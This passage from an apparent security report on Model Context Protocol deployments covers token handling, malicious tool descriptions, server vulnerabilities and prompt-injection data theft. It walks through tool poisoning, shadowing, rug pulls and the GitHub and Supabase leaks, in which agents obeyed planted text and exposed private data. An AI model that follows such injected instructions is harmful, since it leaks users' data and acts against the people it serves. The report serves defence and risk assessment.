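The proxy can fix this by asking the user for approval itself. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a proxy with a fixed client ID to get the user's consent for each newly registered client before sending the user to the other company's login page. The consent page must name the client, list the access it requests and show the address that will receive the result. The proxy must also store approvals separately for each client and reject any address that doesn't exactly match the registered one. Cloudflare's *Securing MCP server* gives developers the same instruction for building such proxies on its platform.

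With this page, the employee in step 4 would see a request from an unfamiliar program instead of nothing, though some people will approve it anyway. The July 2026 specification also discourages the automatic registration used in step 2 and recommends that each client publish its details at a web address instead. An attacker can presumably do that too, so the consent page is still necessary.

Consent for each client doesn't help when the agent itself is the confused deputy. If the shop's agent follows instructions hidden in an email, it does so with access that the employee knowingly approved.

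### Token passthrough

Suppose the shop's order system already has a web API that employees sign in to with OAuth, and a developer adds an MCP server in front of it. As a shortcut, the developer uses token passthrough. The agent's client sends the MCP server a token that the authorization server issued for the order API, and the MCP server forwards it unchanged without checking its audience. The API accepts the token as valid for a real employee and returns the orders.

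Forwarding an employee's token through the MCP server to the API takes little code and preserves the employee's own limits, since the token identifies the employee to the API. But if the server accepts tokens meant for other services, someone who has stolen an order API token can use the server as a relay for taking data. If several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one of them can use it at the others.

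Passthrough also makes incidents harder to investigate. If the MCP server can't read the token, it can't tell clients apart. The API's logs may attribute the request to a different source rather than to the MCP server. Request limits that depend on identifying the caller may fail for the same reason.

The Model Context Protocol specification forbids token passthrough. The MCP server must reject any token not issued for it. If the server needs to call the order API, it obtains a separate token from that API's authorization server and acts as the API's client. A thief then can't use a token issued for one service at the other, and each service can record who called it.

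In *MCPs identity crisis*, a post on a personal blog, peteski22 (2025) complains that the June 2025 specification forbade passthrough without providing a standard way for a server to authenticate to the system behind it, and argues that this left even official servers unable to follow the advice. The July 2026 text suggests, but doesn't require, that the server act as an OAuth client. The easiest way to obey the ban is still to give the MCP server one login with broad access and use it for everyone. This loses the one benefit of passthrough, which was that the order API could identify the employee behind each request.

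### One service account for every employee

Suppose Nadia handles orders from Ireland and Tom handles orders from France. If the database can identify which employee a query is for, it can refuse to show Nadia a French order. A shared service account needs access to the orders of every country whose team uses it, whether that is two countries or 20, and the database can't identify the employee behind each query. An email with hidden instructions that reaches Nadia's agent could then expose French customers as well as Irish ones.

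The MCP server can try to restore the limits in its own code by checking who is asking and filtering the results. Every tool then needs the check, because one tool without it exposes everything the account can read. The server must also take the employee's identity from the token, not from a tool argument, because the model writes the arguments and injected text can change them. A developer could easily leave the check out. OpenAI's sample stdio server, for example, has a single tool that takes a customer ID and returns the matching record to any caller. This is harmless in the sample, which contains one invented customer, but it would be a serious gap in front of a live database.

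The 2026 specification makes this check more important. MCP no longer has its own sessions, so a server that needs to remember something between calls, such as a shopping cart, gives the client an ID and expects it back as an argument. The Model Context Protocol project warns that someone who guesses or obtains another user's ID could use that person's cart. It advises servers to store each ID with the user's identity from the verified token and to refuse the ID from anyone else.

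A shared account also makes it harder to tell who did what. If someone reads 4,000 customer addresses overnight, the database log attributes every query to the MCP server's account. To find the employee, an investigator has to match times in that log with times in the MCP server's log, and then with the application's. This works only if all three logs kept enough detail, and the match may be uncertain if several people were working at once. With per-user credentials, the database log identifies the employee, but it still can't show whether the employee asked for the query or an injected instruction caused it.

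Vaults can hold a separate credential for each person, such as the token for one user's Slack account in Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*. Asking every employee to approve every server takes time, which is one reason companies settle for a shared account. In 2026, the Model Context Protocol project declared stable an MCP extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization. It lets a company grant access through its central login system, so that employees find their servers connected when they first sign in. The extension covers access to the MCP server, so the developer still has to decide how the server logs in to the database.

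Per-user credentials can also be too broad, because they can let an agent do everything the employee can. If Nadia can issue refunds, an agent with her full rights can too, even when its task is to look up a late parcel. The agent needs Nadia's identity with fewer permissions, which the shop sets through its choice of scopes and database role.

Some agents work without an employee present, such as one that checks every night for parcels that haven't moved. No user's credential fits this job, and using one would make the log misleading. A service account is the right choice if only this job uses it and it can read only tracking data.

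## What can a malicious or badly built MCP server do?

An MCP server sends text to the model and runs code the model can't see. A hostile operator can abuse both, and a bug in an honest operator's server can let an attacker do the same. A valid token doesn't prevent this, because it shows only that the agent may use the server.

### Instructions in a tool definition

Suppose the shop's support agent also uses a stranger's MCP server, a free tool that checks whether a postcode exists. The model reads the tool's description before calling it. If the operator has added a line to that description asking for the customer's full order record in a "notes" argument, the model may include it. The operator would then receive the record through what looks like an ordinary postcode check.

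A malicious MCP server can put harmful instructions to the model in a tool's description, an attack called tool poisoning. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) introduced the term and tested the attack on Cursor, a coding agent. The test tool added two numbers, but it also had an extra text argument, and its description included instructions to fill this argument with the contents of two files from the user's computer. Cursor's agent did so, handing over an SSH key, which can be used to log in to other machines, and a settings file that typically holds credentials for other MCP servers. Cursor had asked the user to approve the call, but its approval window didn't show the full arguments, so the user couldn't see the key.

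That test dates from April 2025 and doesn't show how often the attack works on current models. SkillSafe's *MCP Tool Poisoning* cites a January 2026 paper whose automated attacks succeeded up to 84.2% of the time across 12 agents. That is the highest rate, and the average could be much lower.

An operator can also collect data openly. The operator writes the input schema, so a postcode tool can list the customer's name and email address as required arguments, and the model will probably fill them in. OpenAI warns that servers may request data a developer would rather not share, and recommends reviewing what agents send.

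### One server can redirect another's tools

A poisoned tool definition can do harm even if the model never calls that tool. Definitions from all connected servers usually share one context, so the postcode tool's description can include a false rule about the mail server, such as that every draft must also go to a certain address.

A malicious server can change how an agent uses a trusted server's tools, which Invariant Labs calls shadowing. Its researchers demonstrated this by connecting Cursor to a trusted email server and a hostile server with a tool for adding numbers. In the hostile tool's description, they wrote that, for technical reasons, all emails had to go to a certain address. When the user asked for an email to somebody else, the agent sent it to the attacker's address and didn't mention the change. The agent had called only the trusted email tool, so the hostile server didn't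 appear in the record of tool calls. A careful reader could still have found the wrong recipient in the call's arguments.

Servers can also interfere with each other through their tools' names. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, guidance that the US National Security Agency published in May 2026, notes that many clients can't specify which server's tool to call. If two servers both offer a tool called `find_order`, the client may send the call to the wrong one.

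OpenAI's `allowed_tools` setting helps a little because it keeps poisoned definitions of unlisted tools out of the model's context. But it filters by name, so a hostile description under an approved name still gets through. It's safer to leave out servers the task doesn't need, such as a postcode checker when the agent is answering an email about a late parcel.

### Definitions that change after review

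A server's operator can publish a harmless tool definition, wait for people to approve it and then replace it. Researchers call this a rug pull. The NSA describes a demonstration in which an agent was connected to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server. The malicious server showed a harmless description at installation and switched to a hostile one after its second use. The agent then exposed the user's WhatsApp messages without asking.

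Honest servers change often too, so a change alone isn't evidence of an attack. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) studied the official MCP registry, a public list of servers, as it stood in August 2026. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 40.6% had changed what they advertised without changing any identifier. Most had rewritten their general description, which could be as minor as correcting a typo, but 370 had moved to a different web host under the same name. Kraishan thinks most of those moves were routine, but notes that neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

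The registry doesn't store tool definitions, so Kraishan couldn't count changes to them, which matter most for tool poisoning. Among servers that changed, half did so within a day of first being published, so reviewing a server only at installation is a weak safeguard.

OpenAI's Responses API offers some protection against a server that changes a tool description partway through a conversation. The API fetches the server's tool list and records it in an output item called `mcp_list_tools`. It doesn't fetch the list again as long as the application keeps that item in the context, so the new description can't reach the model this way. OpenAI recommends keeping the item for speed and doesn't present it as a security measure.

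This protection lasts for only one conversation. If the shop starts a new conversation for each customer email, the API fetches the list each time, so a malicious change made to a description overnight affects the first email of the morning. If the list was already malicious when a conversation began, it stays in the context until the conversation ends, even if the operator corrects it. The saved list contains only definitions, so the operator can still change the code behind a tool, for example to keep a copy of every order it receives, or put instructions in the tool's results.

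The application can compare the saved list of tools with a copy that someone has reviewed. However, the API can fetch a server's tools and call them within one response, so a tool may run before the application makes the comparison unless calls wait for approval. OpenAI requires approval for MCP calls by default, but developers can turn this requirement off.

### Installing a stdio server

A developer usually installs a stdio server as a package from PyPI or from npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages. Padilla (2026) explains in *Exposed by Design* that such a server runs under the local user's identity and inherits access to that user's files and environment variables. An employee who installs the postcode checker on a laptop is running a stranger's program, which can copy saved passwords as soon as it starts, without having to trick a model.

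Oliveira and Fiser (2025), in *Using Containers to Secure Your MCP Infrastructure*, prefer stdio servers to ones that listen on the network, because other machines can't connect to a stdio server. This keeps outsiders from reaching the server but doesn't protect the user if the server's author is malicious.

An honest author's package can also become malicious. On 9 September 2026, someone with access to the maintainer's account published malware in `@dforge-core/dforge-mcp`, an MCP server on npm. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, the malicious version, 0.2.21, was the latest release for about 36 minutes. When the server started, one line in a large file triggered a series of steps that gave the attacker a remote shell, so people who installed the package but didn't start the server were not affected.

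The malicious release had valid provenance, a signed record of where it was built and from what source code. The record was accurate because the attacker had changed the source code itself. CloudSEK, the security firm that investigated, found no evidence that the attack had succeeded against any organisation. It recommends version 0.2.22 and treats any project file that pins 0.2.21 as a sign of possible infection.

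Starting a stdio server means running a command, which is dangerous if an outsider can choose the command. In April 2026, OX Security reported that MCP's official software kits run the command they receive even if no MCP server starts. OX estimated that up to 200,000 installations could be vulnerable, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads*. Anthropic called the behaviour intended. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* quotes Anthropic's reply that a user must first approve the change to the settings file.

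Anthropic's answer is reasonable for a developer's own laptop, where the developer could run the command anyway. It doesn't cover web applications that let visitors enter a server's settings. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* describes one, GPT Researcher, in which a visitor could run commands on the host machine without logging in. LiteLLM, a gateway that companies put in front of language models, has a similar weakness in versions 1.74.2 to 1.83.6. Two of its pages for testing MCP servers let logged-in users define their own server, which could let them run commands. ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds BerriAI LiteLLM and Check Point Security Gateway Vulnerabilities* reports that the US cybersecurity agency added the flaw to its list of those attackers are already using.

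### Flaws in honest software

Using only remote servers still leaves some risk to the user's own computer. `mcp-remote` is a program that connects desktop agents to remote MCP servers. When an agent connects, the server normally sends it the address where the user should sign in. Aviatrix explains that a hostile server could send a crafted address that made `mcp-remote` run commands on the user's computer.

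The software company JFrog disclosed this flaw, CVE-2025-6514, which scored 9.6 out of 10 for severity. The package had over 437,000 downloads, according to AI Shield Daily (2026), and setup guides from Cloudflare, Hugging Face and Auth0 had directed developers to it. Versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 have the flaw, so users need a later version.

The most serious MCP server flaw disclosed in 2026 is probably CVE-2026-33032 in nginx-ui, a program for managing nginx web servers. Its MCP feature had two network addresses, one that required a login and one that only checked the caller against an allowlist. According to the maintainers, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), the allowlist was empty by default, and the program treated an empty list as permission for everyone. Pluto Security, which discovered the flaw, found 12 exposed tools, including some that rewrite nginx's settings. A single call was enough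 to take over the web server. The attacker could call the tools directly, without an agent, so making the model more cautious would not have helped.

The nginx-ui MCP flaw, CVE-2026-33032, scored 9.8 for severity. Rapid7 dates the patch to 15 March 2026 and the security advisory to 30 March. Attackers were already exploiting the flaw in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Nginx-ui MCP Flaw Actively Exploited in the Wild*. SC Media repeats Pluto's advice to install version 2.3.4 or later, but Averlon's *CVE-2026-33032* lists 2.3.5 as still vulnerable, so a version newer than 2.3.5 is the safer choice.

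In October 2026, IBM disclosed two flaws in Langflow, a tool for building agents, both with a severity score of 9.8. One gave a full administrator session to anyone who requested it, because automatic login was on by default. *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) reports that versions 1.0.0 to 1.12.8 are affected.

Well-known organisations also write flawed servers. Anthropic publishes an MCP server for Git, the version-control system, as a model for other developers. Techzine's *Multiple vulnerabilities found in Anthropic's Git MCP server* describes three flaws in it. Anthropic patched them in December 2025, six months after the security company Cyata reported them. An attacker could exploit the flaws by getting the agent to read a hostile file or web page. If the agent also had Anthropic's file-system server, the attacker could run shell commands. A company that reviewed each server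 separately could have missed this worst outcome.

Another possible flaw in an MCP server is server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets the server to fetch an address the attacker chooses. That address may be on an internal network that the attacker can't reach directly. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports on work by the researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin, who says that Google, JPMorgan and a French government agency have all fixed this flaw in their MCP servers.

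### How common are these flaws?

The best 2026 survey, by Kraishan, covers source code from 14,353 of the 21,643 servers in the official registry. A scanner searched the code for 31 patterns that suggest a security problem. Kraishan then checked by hand a sample of 294 findings and 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing. Only 56% of the sampled findings were real. The scanner flagged 11.1% of servers for a high-severity problem, but correcting for false alarms lowers that to about 7.6%, or one server in 13. One person did all the checking, and nobody tested whether an attacker could exploit the problems.

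Most of that 7.6% comes from servers with careless network settings, such as accepting connections from any machine or switching authentication off. Command injection, in which text from a tool call runs as a system command, affected only about 0.2% of servers. Yet it's one of the most common types in *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), a collection of 24 confirmed MCP flaws from public vulnerability records up to February 2026, probably because people report the flaws that do the most damage. A company choosing a server is more likely to find weak settings than a severe bug, but one severe bug can let an attacker take over the whole machine.

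Kraishan's scanner found no tool poisoning in any server, but it had recovered tool definitions from only about a third of the code repositories and could recognise only obvious wording. It also couldn't detect an operator who publishes clean code and runs something else. An earlier study of 1,899 open-source servers, cited in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026), found tool poisoning in 5.5% of them. Different detection methods may explain much of the gap. Kraishan's result is good evidence that blatant poisoning is rare in the official registry, but weak evidence about subtle cases or servers listed elsewhere.

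Padilla tested live servers instead of reading code. In July 2026 he confirmed 640 MCP servers on the public internet, attacked 414 of them and found 68 flaws worth reporting. Of the servers he tested, 91.8% didn't use OAuth. This may be less serious than it sounds, because some servers have nothing to protect. OpenAI's documentation server, for instance, needs no login. Padilla also counted 687 tools that could run shell commands without access controls, which is much harder to justify.

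A server's popularity is a poor guide to its safety. Kraishan found almost no relationship between a server's GitHub stars and the number of problems in its code. Servers that had quietly changed their listings had nearly three times the odds of a high-severity problem, perhaps because the same teams are careless with both their listings and their code.

### The NSA's findings and recommendations

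The NSA concluded in May 2026 that companies had adopted MCP faster than its security had developed. It mainly criticized MCP for leaving important protections to each developer. Access control is optional, and many servers have none. Servers that do check who is calling often don't distinguish callers who may only read records from those who may delete them. An approved server can often gain new abilities without being approved again. The NSA also found that many servers keep few useful logs, and that attackers can overload some servers with requests that look legitimate.

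The report cites the November 2025 version of the protocol. The July 2026 revision made some of the report's criticism out of date, including the parts about sessions, but authorization is still optional.

The NSA recommends choosing actively maintained servers and auditing their code under the company's strictest rules. Companies should separate tools for public data, such as weather, from tools that handle health or financial records, and route outgoing connections through a proxy with an allowlist. Servers should check every argument for size, range and context, and companies should treat every result as untrusted, even from vetted servers. The NSA also advises companies to keep an inventory of their MCP servers, patch them, and scan their networks for unapproved servers.

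Most of this is ordinary security practice that a company could start on this week. The NSA's proposal to sign each MCP message and give it an expiry time is harder to adopt, because both the client and the server have to support it, and a company can't add that support to another company's server.

### Choosing, pinning and isolating servers

OpenAI recommends using a server hosted by the service's own operator, such as Stripe's server for Stripe payments. Stripe already holds the payment records, whereas a third party's server would expose them to someone new. For private data, the NSA prefers a server that the company runs locally. The shop can follow both recommendations by using the carrier's own server for tracking and running its own server for the order database.

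A marketplace listing doesn't prove who operates a server. Oliveira and Fiser checked 22,000 listings and found 746 whose code repository had disappeared or become private. If the original owner has given up the GitHub username, an attacker can register it and publish a malicious server at the old address.

Pinning means setting the software to use one exact version instead of the latest. A company that had pinned an earlier version of the dForge server wouldn't have received the malicious release. The pin should also cover the packages the server depends on and include a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. Pinning also keeps old flaws in place, so someone has to review and install updates. A company can't pin the code of a remote server, because the operator controls it. Kraishan suggests that clients record a remote server's host name at first use and alert the user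 if it changes.

Invariant Labs recommends hashing tool descriptions as well. When an agent inside Microsoft connects to a server, the company's software compares the tool descriptions with the approved version. If a description has changed, the software blocks calls to that tool and triggers a new review. Microsoft says some parts of this system, such as automatic detection of unknown servers, are still goals. A small company could start by saving a copy of each tool's definition and running a script that stops the agent if the current definition differs from the saved one.

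Local servers should run in containers. Oliveira and Fiser recommend a low-privilege user account inside the container, read-only files where possible, access to only the folder the server needs, and outgoing connections only to named addresses. The container should never have access to the user's home directory or to Docker's control socket, which could let the server take over the host. Developers need to check these settings themselves, because only 1,276 of the 5,414 MCP projects that came with container instructions set up a low-privilege account.

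A container doesn't limit what a server can do with a valid token for an outside service, so a server with permission to delete every order can still delete them all. Some servers offer a read-only mode, but Oliveira and Fiser found that some of these modes only ask the model not to change anything, and they recommend giving the server a read-only token instead. A container also doesn't change what the model reads, so a poisoned tool definition works just as well from inside one.

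## How does outside text turn a trusted connection against its owner, and how often does it work?

An attacker can misuse an MCP connection even if the server isn't malicious, has no bugs and offers harmless tool definitions. The attacker only needs to get the model to read their text. In tests published in 2026, a single attempt on the most resistant models rarely worked, but the success rate was seldom zero, and attackers can usually try again.

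### A customer's email address in a URL

The customer records in OpenAI's example of a leak through a URL are in a CRM, the database where a company keeps its customers' details. Suppose a salesperson asks an agent to read another company's public announcement and compare it with the CRM's records on that company. The agent has a tool that fetches web pages and a tool that searches the CRM but can't change it. An attacker who can add text to the announcement page could steal a customer's email address like this:

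1. The agent fetches the page, and the attacker's text enters the context with the rest. It tells the model to look up a certain customer, then open a web address that ends with that customer's email address.
2. The model calls the CRM search tool. This is an ordinary search, so the tool allows it and returns the customer's record.
3. The model writes a URL made up of the attacker's domain and the customer's email address, and calls the web tool to fetch it.
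4. The attacker's server receives the request and logs the URL, as web servers normally do. It can send back a blank page.

The web and CRM tools could only read. But requesting a web page sends its address to whoever runs the site, and here the model had written that address. OpenAI's remedy is to do the web research and the CRM search in separate requests.

Data may still leak after the web tool is removed, because many applications display images in the model's answers. If an answer contains an image link with the customer's email address in it, the salesperson's browser sends that address to the image's server when it loads the image. OpenAI therefore tells developers to embed image URLs from tool results only if they trust the domain. An ordinary link can leak data in the same way if the salesperson clicks it.

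### The three conditions for theft

The CRM theft required private data, text from an outsider and a way to send data out. Without access to the CRM, the agent would have had no private data to steal. If it hadn't read the attacker's page, it would have had no reason to look up that customer. If it hadn't been able to fetch a URL or display an image, the email address would have stayed in its context, where the attacker couldn't see it.

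Willison (2025), the programmer who also coined the term "prompt injection", named this combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. The article lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found such leaks since April 2023, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. This is sensible because nobody can check every sentence an attacker might write, but a developer can check whether an agent can contact an outside address.

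A vendor can do this only for its own product. MCP lets users combine tools from different companies, so one server may supply private data and another a way to send it out, without either company knowing. The person who connects the servers has to check for this combination.

The shop's late-parcel agent can meet all three conditions without any web tool. The customer's email is text from an outsider, the order database holds private data, and the agent's reply can carry that data back to the person who wrote the email. If the agent sends replies itself, a customer who finds the right wording could get it to reply with other people's addresses. If it only saves a draft, the employee has a chance to catch the data before it is sent.

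Text from outsiders also turns up in places that look internal, such as a company's own database, which contains delivery notes, support messages and account names that customers typed in. Google Cloud's *AI security and safety* describes an agent that summarises a database record and might follow an instruction in it to call a tool that deletes everything. Google recommends putting the record between tags and telling the model never to treat the tagged text as an instruction. This takes little effort and probably helps, but Ye and colleagues found with open models that how text sounds can affect a model more than how it is labelled.

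### Meta's Rule of Two

Willison's three conditions describe theft. They don't cover Google's example, in which the attacker destroys data and has no need to receive any. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, builds on Willison's idea and covers both cases. Under this rule, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It can process untrustworthy input.
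- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as deleting a record or making a payment. Suppose the shop's agent can read customers' emails, look up orders and issue refunds, but can't send messages. It passes Willison's test because it has no obvious way to leak data, but it fails Meta's because an email could cause it to refund an order that arrived on time.

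An agent that needs all three properties shouldn't work alone, according to Meta. A person should approve its actions, or the developer should find another reliable way to check them. Meta gives examples of agents that do without one property:

| Agent | What it keeps | What its developer restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | Web search and the user's private details | A person confirms each booking or payment, and the agent can't visit URLs it wrote itself |
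| Web researcher | Untrusted pages and requests to any site | The browser runs in a sandbox with no saved logins and little private data |
| Internal coding agent | Some production systems and the power to change them | A filter admits only data from approved authors |

The coding agent is closest to this report's subject, and its restriction is probably the hardest to maintain, because programmers constantly read bug reports, documentation and code by strangers. A filter strict enough to keep all of that out would make the agent much less useful, and Meta expects that people will have to correct the filter's false alarms.

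An agent can also change which two properties it has partway through a session. In the CRM example, it could read the public announcement first, then permanently lose its ability to communicate externally before it gains access to the CRM. The attacker's text would still be in the context and could still distort the comparison the salesperson receives. But the agent couldn't send the customer's email address anywhere, as long as the application didn't load images from URLs the model had written.

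The Rule of Two is easy to apply at the design stage but rather coarse. An agent that can look up one order and an agent that can read the whole database both have "access to private data", though an attacker would gain far more from the second. For this reason, Meta presents the rule as an addition to least privilege. Meta also warns that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or a user who approves every request without looking.

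### How a public bug report exposed private code on GitHub

In May 2025, Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* demonstrated the theft on GitHub's official MCP server. The researchers created a user with several private repositories and a public one, which held a Pac-Man game. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public GitHub repository. The researchers filed one asking for information about the game's author. According to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, they added that the author didn't care about privacy, so the agent should include everything it found.

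The user then asked Claude Opus 4, in Claude Desktop, to look at the game's open issues. The agent read the planted issue, searched the user's private repositories and opened a pull request on the public one. The pull request exposed the names of private projects, the user's salary and their plan to move to South America.

One non-malicious server met all three conditions because it could read public issues, read private repositories and write to public ones. The data never left GitHub, so an allowlist of domains would not have helped. The only obstacle was Claude Desktop's default setting, which asks the user to confirm each tool call. Invariant says many users switch to "Always Allow" and stop watching.

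Invariant concluded that the server's code had no flaw and that GitHub couldn't solve the problem alone. It proposed limiting an agent to one repository per session, a rule its own commercial product can enforce. If the job needs only the public repository, a company can get much the same result with an access token that covers only that repository.

GitHub nevertheless made several changes. In August 2025, it announced that its hosted MCP server now scans tool calls that involve public repositories and blocks them if they contain an exposed secret, such as a password or key (GitHub, 2025). The scan would stop some damaging leaks but wouldn't have stopped this one, because a salary doesn't look like a password or key.

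In December, GitHub added a filter, on by default, that removes hidden text from issues and pull requests before the model reads them. It strips invisible characters, unsafe HTML and text that a web page wouldn't display. This makes it harder for attackers to hide instructions from maintainers, who might delete an issue if they saw them. But many public projects have hundreds of open issues that nobody has read closely, so an attacker can still write instructions to the model in visible English.

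GitHub's optional lockdown mode would have stopped the demonstration. On public repositories, it limits the server to showing the agent issues, pull requests and comments by people with push access (permission to change the code). If the agent requests an issue by anybody else, it gets an error. This also hides useful bug reports, because strangers file many of them on public projects. When a developer proposed such a filter in 2025, DevClass called it interesting but crude. Lockdown mode suits an agent that writes code for a fixed team, but not one that sorts incoming bug reports.

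GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package* (2026) describes a bug in lockdown mode in copies of the server that handle several users over the web. The server kept the first user's connection to GitHub and used that user's credentials for everyone's lockdown checks. Companies that run their own copy should check whether the advisory covers their version.

A simpler measure, limiting which tools the agent loads, may protect better than any of these. Since December 2025, developers have been able to choose individual tools from the GitHub server. An agent that has only the tools for reading files and issues can't open a pull request, so the planted issue could not have made it publish anything through GitHub. GitHub promotes this setting mainly because it reduces context use, by 60 to 90% if the developer loads only three to ten common tools.

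### How a support ticket exposed a Supabase database

A few weeks later, General Analysis published a similar attack on the MCP server of the database host Supabase, summarised in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025). A company stores its customers' support messages in the same database as its private records. A customer files a ticket that contains instructions for an AI agent. Later, a developer asks the coding agent Cursor to list the latest tickets. The agent reads the instructions, queries a private table called `integration_tokens`, which holds credentials for other services, and adds the contents to the ticket as a new message. The customer then opens the ticket and reads the credentials.

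As in the previous case, one server supplied everything the attack needed, and the data left by an ordinary route, since a support database is meant to show messages to customers. The attacker needed a login only for the help page.

The agent could read the tokens because it connected to the database through an account called `service_role`. That account is exempt from row-level security, a set of rules Supabase customers can use to limit which rows of a table each account can see. With a narrower account, the agent could have read the same malicious ticket but not the tokens.

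Supabase replied that September with *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), which reports that no customer is known to have lost data this way and denies that MCP bypasses row-level security. The denial is correct, since row-level security stays in force, but it isn't very reassuring. Supabase concedes that the server in the demonstration ran with higher privileges, and row-level security doesn't restrict an account that is exempt from it.

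Supabase largely agreed with its critics on the main issue. It had tried wrapping query results in warnings not to follow commands inside them, and tested the warnings on weaker models that were more likely to follow such commands. It had also experimented with classifiers to detect dangerous content. These measures lowered the risk without removing it.

Supabase also offers a read-only mode, which its documentation already recommended when General Analysis published its findings. Willison points out that this mode stops the agent from leaking data through the ticket, because the agent can no longer write to it. The data is still exposed if the agent has another way to send it. Cursor can use several MCP servers at once, and a web tool from one of them would let the agent send data out, as in the CRM example. Supabase says prompt injection remains the main concern in read-only mode.

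Supabase's strongest advice is never to connect agents directly to production data. It recommends giving them a test database, or a copy with the personal details removed. Supabase admits that many of its customers don't work this way. People who build software by describing it to an AI often have only a live database. For companies that run the whole system themselves, Supabase suggests CaMeL, a design in which one model reads untrusted text and a separate model chooses which tools to call.

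### Success rates on current models

The GitHub and Supabase demonstrations show that the attack can work, but not how often it does. They are also more than a year old, and newer models resist injected instructions much better. Researchers measure this resistance by the attack success rate, the percentage of attacks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

The widest recent comparison uses a benchmark from Gray Swan, a security company. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) gives its size as 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, which cover coding, tool use and the control of screens. These are the results when the attacker gets 15 attempts:

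| Model | Attack success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |

With a single attempt, the rate for Opus 5 was 0.2%. The best and worst models in the table differ tenfold, so it makes sense to consider injection resistance when choosing a model for an agent that reads strangers' emails. A company that switches to a cheaper model may get one that attackers can fool more often.

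OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 against both direct attacks by the user and instructions hidden in material the agent reads. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, direct attacks written by an automated attacker succeeded against the Sol version about 0.05% of the time. Hidden instructions succeeded against Sol 3.77% of the time, about 75 times as often, and against Terra and Luna 3.32% and 2.94% of the time. The rates for hidden instructions are the relevant ones for MCP, because these attacks arrive through emails, web pages and tool results. Quoting only the 0.05% figure would therefore understate the risk.

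Anthropic's best-known figure is for Claude in Chrome, an extension that lets Claude operate a web browser. *Use Claude in Chrome safely* reports an attack success rate of less than 0.08% for Claude Opus 4.8 with the extension's safeguards, which include one classifier that checks incoming content and another that checks each action. Anthropic ran the test internally, combining attack techniques already known to be effective. The figure does not directly measure the risk to an order database connected through MCP, where the agent may use a different model and have none of those classifiers.

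Newer browser tests cover Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 test scenarios. According to The Space Lab, that result applies to "auto mode", where extra safeguards check what Claude reads and review risky actions before they run. Without those safeguards, 3.70% of attacks succeeded.

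Zero successes in 129 scenarios is an excellent result, but it doesn't rule out a success rate of 2% or lower. If attackers could succeed in 2.3% of all such scenarios, a random sample of 129 would still contain no successes about one time in 20.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card. It also warned that Opus 5.5 was more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released more models since then, so developers should look up the figures for the one they use.

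How often injected instructions succeed can depend as much on the setting as on the model. In February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat, none of 200 injection attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even without safeguards. When the model controlled a graphical screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. A shop that connects an agent to its orders through narrow MCP tools can't assume that either number applies. The best test would be to plant harmless instructions in a copy of its own system and count how often the agent follows them.

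### What 0.08% means over many attempts

A rate below 0.08% sounds negligible, and for a single attack it nearly is. Suppose that each attack succeeds with probability *p*, and that the result of one attack has no effect on the next. Each attack then fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all of *n* attacks fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

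For *p* = 0.0008, which is 0.08%, the results are:

| Number of attacks | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08% |
| 100 | 7.7% |
| 1,000 | 55% |
| 5,000 | 98% |

The chance of at least one success passes 50% at 867 attacks. An attacker can send that many emails in minutes at almost no cost. Anthropic's published figure is "less than" 0.08%, so these percentages are upper limits for attacks like those in its test.

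The shop's risk depends on how many attacks its agent receives, not how many tasks it handles. If one email a week contains hidden instructions, a 0.08% success rate gives about a 4% chance of at least one successful attack in a year. At the 3.77% that OpenAI measured for GPT-5.6 Sol, the chance is about 86%. The two companies used different tests, so these figures don't fairly compare their models, but they show how much the shop's estimate depends on which published rate it uses.

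The same formula explains why Willison is suspicious of products advertised as blocking 95% of attacks. If each attack has a 5% chance of getting past the filter, an attacker who makes 20 different attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. Willison writes that in web security, 95% is "very much a failing grade". The best models now do far better than that on known attacks, and his June 2025 remark that a model would very probably obey a simple malicious web page no longer describes them.

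### Why real attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but published results show that they aren't. Some tests report success rates for both single and repeated attempts, so we can compare the formula's predictions with the actual results. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

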